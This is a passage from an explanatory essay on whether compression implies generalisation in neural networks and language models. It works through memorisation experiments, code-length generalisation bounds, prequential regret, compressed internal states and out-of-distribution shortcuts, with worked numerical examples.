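For a large language model, the best evidence would come from adding text with known rules to its training data. *Hubble* (2025) provides a template with a set of open models that have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The models come in pairs that differ only in whether their training data included inserted text, such as book passages, biographies and test questions. The models memorised inserted text better when it made up a larger share of the training data, and could forget it if it stopped appearing later in training.

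Researchers could insert strings from artificial languages in the same way, some once and others thousands of times, and hold out other strings from each language for testing. Suppose that encoding a string using only the language's rules takes 21 bits on average. The model trained without the insertions uses 60 bits per test string, while the model trained with them uses 24 bits per test string and 20 per inserted string. Learning the rules has therefore saved the second model 36 bits per test string, and learning them fully would save another 3. Its code for the inserted strings is 1 bit shorter than the rules alone allow, so it has also memorised at least 1 bit per inserted string. The 4-bit gap between inserted and test strings could include more memorisation, but also damage to what the model has learned of the rules, as in the largest grammar network. Tracking both code lengths throughout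 training would help to separate the two.

The minimum code length of ordinary text is unknown, so measuring memorisation there requires a different experiment. One could remove duplicates from a corpus, split it at random and train a model on each half. Each document would have one code length from a model that had seen it and another from an equally good model that had not. The difference would measure memorisation without the need for a larger reference model. Quotations and facts that occur in both halves would still count as regularities, even if both models had learned them by rote, so researchers would have to test separately whether the models can apply what they have learned in new combinations.

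Researchers could also use such models to test the measures themselves. For each model, they would calculate the requential code length, the size of the compressed weights and the information in the internal states. They could then check which of these change when the inserted text contains more rules, and which change when it contains more strings to memorise.

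## Whether better compression means better generalisation

Much of the appeal of all four views comes from the idea that a model that compresses its data well will also do well on new data. This can mean that a model with a short code predicts new text from the same source about as well as its training text, which has been proved under certain conditions. It can also mean that models that compress better get higher benchmark scores, which is an empirical question. Or it can mean that they cope better with data unlike their training data. There is no such theorem for this third claim, and there is some evidence against it.

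### A guarantee from code length

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions after training on n independent samples. DeMoss and colleagues give the guarantee in this form:

test error ≤ training error + √((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

The test error is the share of wrong answers on new samples from the same source. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the model, but the length of any actual code for the model can replace it, since that can only make the bound looser. The term 2 log K accounts for the bits that tell the decoder where the code ends, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

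K appears in the formula because training picks the model after seeing the data. If 1,024 models guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, on average one of them gets all ten right, but its score doesn't predict how it will do on new questions. For a single model fixed in advance, the probability that its training error is more than t below its test error is at most e^(−2nt²). To cover every model at once, the proof divides δ among them and gives a model with a K-bit code the share δ × 2^(−K). The shares add up to at most δ by the Kraft inequality. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to a model's share and solving for t gives the square root above, apart from the small term for marking the end of the code.

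If a model has a complexity of one billion bits, K is 693 million, because the formula uses natural logarithms and so needs K in nats, and a bit is 0.693 nats. For a δ of 0.01, the other two terms add less than 50, which is negligible. With ten billion independent samples, the formula divides 693 million by 20 billion to give 0.035, whose square root is about 0.19. If the model gets 10% of its training questions wrong, it therefore gets at most 29% of new ones wrong, with 99% probability. Halving the gap would take four times as many samples or a code a quarter as long.

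Complexity and training error both have to be small for the bound to be useful:

| Model | Complexity, bits | Training error | Largest gap | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | about 0 | 50% | about 0 | 50% |
| The model above | 1 billion | 10% | 19% | 29% |
| Lookup table | 10 billion | 0% | 59% | 59% |

The lookup table fits the training data perfectly, but the guaranteed limit on its test error is worse than a coin toss. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) gives a tighter bound on the test error, (K + log(1/δ))/n, for models that make no training errors. Under this bound, such a model of one billion bits would have a test error of at most 7%. For the lookup table the bound is 69%, which is still too high to be useful.

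The guarantee doesn't rule out that a model with a long code may still generalise very well. It also requires the code to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, one could assign a one-bit code to a lookup table of the training data, and the table would count as simple.

### Adapting the guarantee to text

The proof requires an error with a maximum, but log loss has no maximum. A model that gives the next token a probability of almost zero can have an enormous loss, so a few such tokens in new text could make the average loss much higher than it was in training. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) solves this by mixing the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If the uniform distribution has a weight of 0.1 and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, the loss on any token is at most 18.9 bits,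 and the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to it. The gap is then the square root multiplied by the range of possible losses, which is 18.8 bits here. For the complexity and sample size in the example, the gap is 3.5 bits.

The samples also have to be independent, but successive tokens are not, since "York" is much more likely than usual after "New". Lotfi and colleagues therefore count each document as one sample, which makes n far smaller. With 10 million documents and a model of one billion bits, the gap would be about 110 bits per token, while the loss from guessing at random is only 15.6. The bound would then be vacuous, meaning no better than random guessing.

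To avoid this, they trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 whose weights could move from their random starting values in only a small number of directions. The model can then be encoded as its rounded coordinates along those directions and a few settings. This produced the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, but the model often wrote ungrammatical text.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count tokens instead of documents as samples. They keep each context from the text fixed and consider drawing the next token again from the source. The difference between a token's loss and its expected loss in that context tends to average out over a long text, even though the tokens depend on each other. With over a trillion tokens as samples, a model can have a much longer code,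 so they could use ordinary LLaMA2 models rounded to 2 bits per weight.

| Model | Sample | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary training | Document | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, restricted training | Document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B | Token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

These bounds are poor for ranking models. The restricted version of GPT-2 has a much better guarantee than ordinary GPT-2, but its loss on unseen text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary version. Likewise, the bound for LLaMA2-70B is looser than the one for LLaMA2-7B because the larger model's code is about ten times as long.

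Counting tokens also weakens the guarantee, which then covers new continuations of contexts from the training data but not new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that predicting these continuations still requires generalisation, since many contexts have several plausible continuations and a model that had stored only the original one would do badly on the others. This argument is reasonable at the beginning of a sentence, but weaker where the context nearly determines the next token.

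### Bounds from requential codes

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, replaced most of the square root with a term that shrinks faster. In nats per token, the gap is at most

C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C

where C is the length of the model's code divided by the number of training tokens, V is the size of the vocabulary and Σ measures how much the loss varies. For compute-optimal models, with 20 training tokens per parameter, a code of 4 bits per parameter gives a C of 0.14. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a Σ of 0.3, the gap is then about 3.1 bits per token. A code of 1 bit per parameter would reduce it to about 1.0.

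Qiu and colleagues found codes of about this length with requential coding, which records only how a teacher's choices steer the model's training. They put these lengths into the formula for models with up to a billion parameters and compared the resulting bounds with those from 4-bit quantization, again assuming that quantization loses no accuracy. The requential code gave tighter bounds for compute-optimal models, and the bounds improved as the models grew.

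Their most detailed figures are for web text split into single characters. With the training data fixed at 2 billion characters, the bound fell from 2.18 to 1.99 bits per character as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Random guessing would give 6.58. When the data grew along with the model, the gap for the largest of these models was at most 0.38 bits per character.

The gap shrinks because larger compute-optimal models need fewer bits per parameter. Apart from the smallest models, the decline followed a power law, and the gap would approach zero if this continued indefinitely. Finzi and colleagues made a similar prediction in 2025, but based it on the prequential estimate of the model's share, which is not the length of a real code. The requential result uses a real code, but extending the trend to larger models is still an extrapolation. The gap would also shrink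 slowly, because reducing C a hundredfold reduces the √C term only tenfold.

Researchers do not need these bounds to measure how well a model predicts new text, because they can test it directly. For yes-or-no questions, a test on 10 million fresh samples gives the error rate to within about 0.05 percentage points with 99% probability, whatever the model's complexity. The bounds are useful as an explanation because they show that the model is too simple, relative to its data, for memorisation to account for most of its low training loss. As Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, the bounds do not explain why training finds such simple models. The requential bounds apply to the student that the code describes, with its predictions slightly smoothed, and not to a network trained directly on the text.

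Qiu and colleagues also trained a model for several passes over the same 100 million tokens. Its training loss kept falling, but its code grew fast enough to outweigh this, so the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose. They present this as a prediction that the training and test losses gradually diverge, as one would expect from memorisation. The exact turning point is less informative, because a requential code never gets shorter. With a fixed dataset, every extra pass therefore raises the complexity term, even if the model is still learning something useful. A rising upper bound also does not show that the test loss is rising.

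The same method works for later stages of training, where the code can be much shorter because it has to describe only what depends on the new data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) encodes only the change this training makes to an existing model's weights. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) encodes a small add-on to a frozen model. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that do machine-learning research and check their work against validation data. If an agent's result depends on 10,000 validation examples only through a 1,000-bit message, the gap is at most 0.19, as in the first example, because the ratio of bits to samples is the same.

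### What a short prequential code shows

A two-part code includes a separate description of the model, and the length of that description can go straight into a generalisation bound. A prequential code has no separate model description, so deriving a bound from it requires a different argument.

In prequential coding, the network encodes each batch before training on it, so if the data come in random order, a short code means that the network predicted unseen data well during training. A short code is weaker evidence about the final network, which could still have overfitted at the end of training.

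In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang and colleagues try to connect the prequential code to the final network. They start from their result that, if their condition on the fit holds, the regret (the model's share of the prequential code) is on average at least the description length of the weights. They then use the regret to bound the number of errors on a fixed test set.

That bound is too weak to rule anything out, because it allows a test error of 100% however small the regret is. Training depends on how the examples were split into a training set and a test set, so the proof includes the split in the model's description. A description that names the split could label every training example correctly and every test example wrongly. For networks trained without randomness, the formula rules out only outcomes whose probability is below δ/2 divided by the number of possible splits.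 If a network is wrong on exactly the test examples, a random split would separate its right answers from its wrong ones with probability 1 divided by the number of splits, which is above that threshold. The version for randomised training has the same weakness.

The experiments seem more encouraging. Yang and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different depths, batch sizes and other settings. The correlation between the regret and the gap between training and test loss was 0.92. For the best measure based on the information bottleneck, the correlation with this gap was 0.84, and for an estimate of the information in the weights it was 0.25. The results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

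However, regret and the generalisation gap are defined in nearly the same way. Per label, the regret is the average loss on labels the network had not yet trained on, minus the final training loss. The gap is the loss on test labels minus the same final training loss. A strong correlation would therefore be likely even if complexity had nothing to do with generalisation. The correlation does show that one can estimate the gap without setting aside a test set, which is useful when data are scarce.

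Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final network's test loss instead of its training loss. The difference matters most for memorisation. Suppose a network trains on random labels from ten classes. Each new label takes at least 3.32 bits to encode on average, since there is no pattern to learn. If the network eventually memorises all the labels, its training loss falls to zero and its regret is at least 3.32 bits per label, but its test loss cannot fall below 3.32 bits. If each new label takes about 3.32 bits, the excess description length is about zero, or negative if the network makes confident mistakes on the test labels. So a high regret can come from memorising, whereas a high excess description length means the network learned something that helps with new data. But because excess description length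 includes the test loss, it is not independent evidence that compression causes generalisation.

### Compressed states can hide a memorised dataset

Yang and colleagues cite a counterexample by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues (2020) that applies to the view that compression happens in the internal states. In it, a network memorises the label of each training input but still appears to compress. For example, a network could store the labels of 50,000 training images and use each image's label as its internal state for that image. With ten classes, the states would carry at most 3.32 bits about each image, so they would look extremely compressed, but the network may do no better than chance on new images.

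The stored labels are in the weights, so a measure of the information in the states misses them. Yang and colleagues note that a rigorous bound based on the information bottleneck therefore needs a second term for how much the network itself depends on the training data. They prove that this term is at most the description length of the weights. Compressed states can therefore help guarantee generalisation, but only if the weights also have a short description.

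### Data from a different source

None of these guarantees covers data from a different source, where preferring short codes can even be harmful. Suppose two rules fit a million training examples perfectly. One copies a number that happens to equal the answer and takes 30 bits to state. The other computes the answer and takes 200 bits. With a δ of 0.01, the bound for models without training errors limits test error to 0.003% for the copying rule and 0.014% for the computing rule. Choosing the shortest code means choosing the copying rule, and its guarantee holds for data from the same source. But in a new setting where the number no longer equals the answer, the copying rule gets everything wrong.

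*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* compares two kinds of model that solve problems in several steps. An ordinary model has access to everything it has written so far, while a recursive one opens a separate context for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. Given enough data, both did well on problems like those in training, but the ordinary model's accuracy collapsed on solutions only modestly longer than those in training, while the recursive model remained accurate on much longer ones. The ordinary model can represent the right rule with little extra complexity, but it can also learn shortcuts that rely on text outside the current subproblem. Hiding that text helped more than a general preference for simplicity did.

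In *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression*, Sugiyama and Uchida (2026) derive lower bounds on the error, with separate terms for overfitting and for a mismatch between the task and the kinds of solution the learning method favours. Even on familiar data, a method can therefore produce simple models that do not overfit but are wrong for the task.

Benchmarks differ from training text in form and often in content, so correlations with benchmark scores test something the theorems leave out. Lotfi and colleagues found a correlation of 97.9% between the quantity their token-level bounds limit and the average accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks. But the models differed in size, so this correlation has the same weakness as the others between loss and scores. It also concerns loss rather than complexity, so it supports using loss to predict scores but not the claim that a simpler model with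 the same loss would score higher.

### Comparing models with the same training loss

Testing that claim requires models that differ in complexity but not in size, data or training loss. The models should also see each text many times during training. Finzi and colleagues note that the gap between training and test loss tends to be extremely small when language models see each text only once or a few times, so there would be little gap for complexity to explain.

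Researchers could train many copies of one network for several passes over the same 100 million tokens, randomly assigning how strongly training favours simple weights in each copy. They could do this by adding noise to the weights during training, for example, as DeMoss and colleagues did with their arithmetic networks. They would save every copy at the same training loss and measure its complexity by compressing the weights with one method and one tolerance. Another group of copies should get a form of regularisation that does not make the weights more compressible, because noise might improve generalisation for reasons unrelated to compression.

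If the simpler copies had a lower loss on new text from the same source and the other regularised copies did not, this would be good evidence that simplicity itself helps. The researchers could then test all the copies on text from other sources and on problems where a shortcut learned from the training data gives the wrong answer. The theorems don't cover those tests, and the simpler copies could do worse on them if the shortcut takes fewer bits to describe than the right rule.
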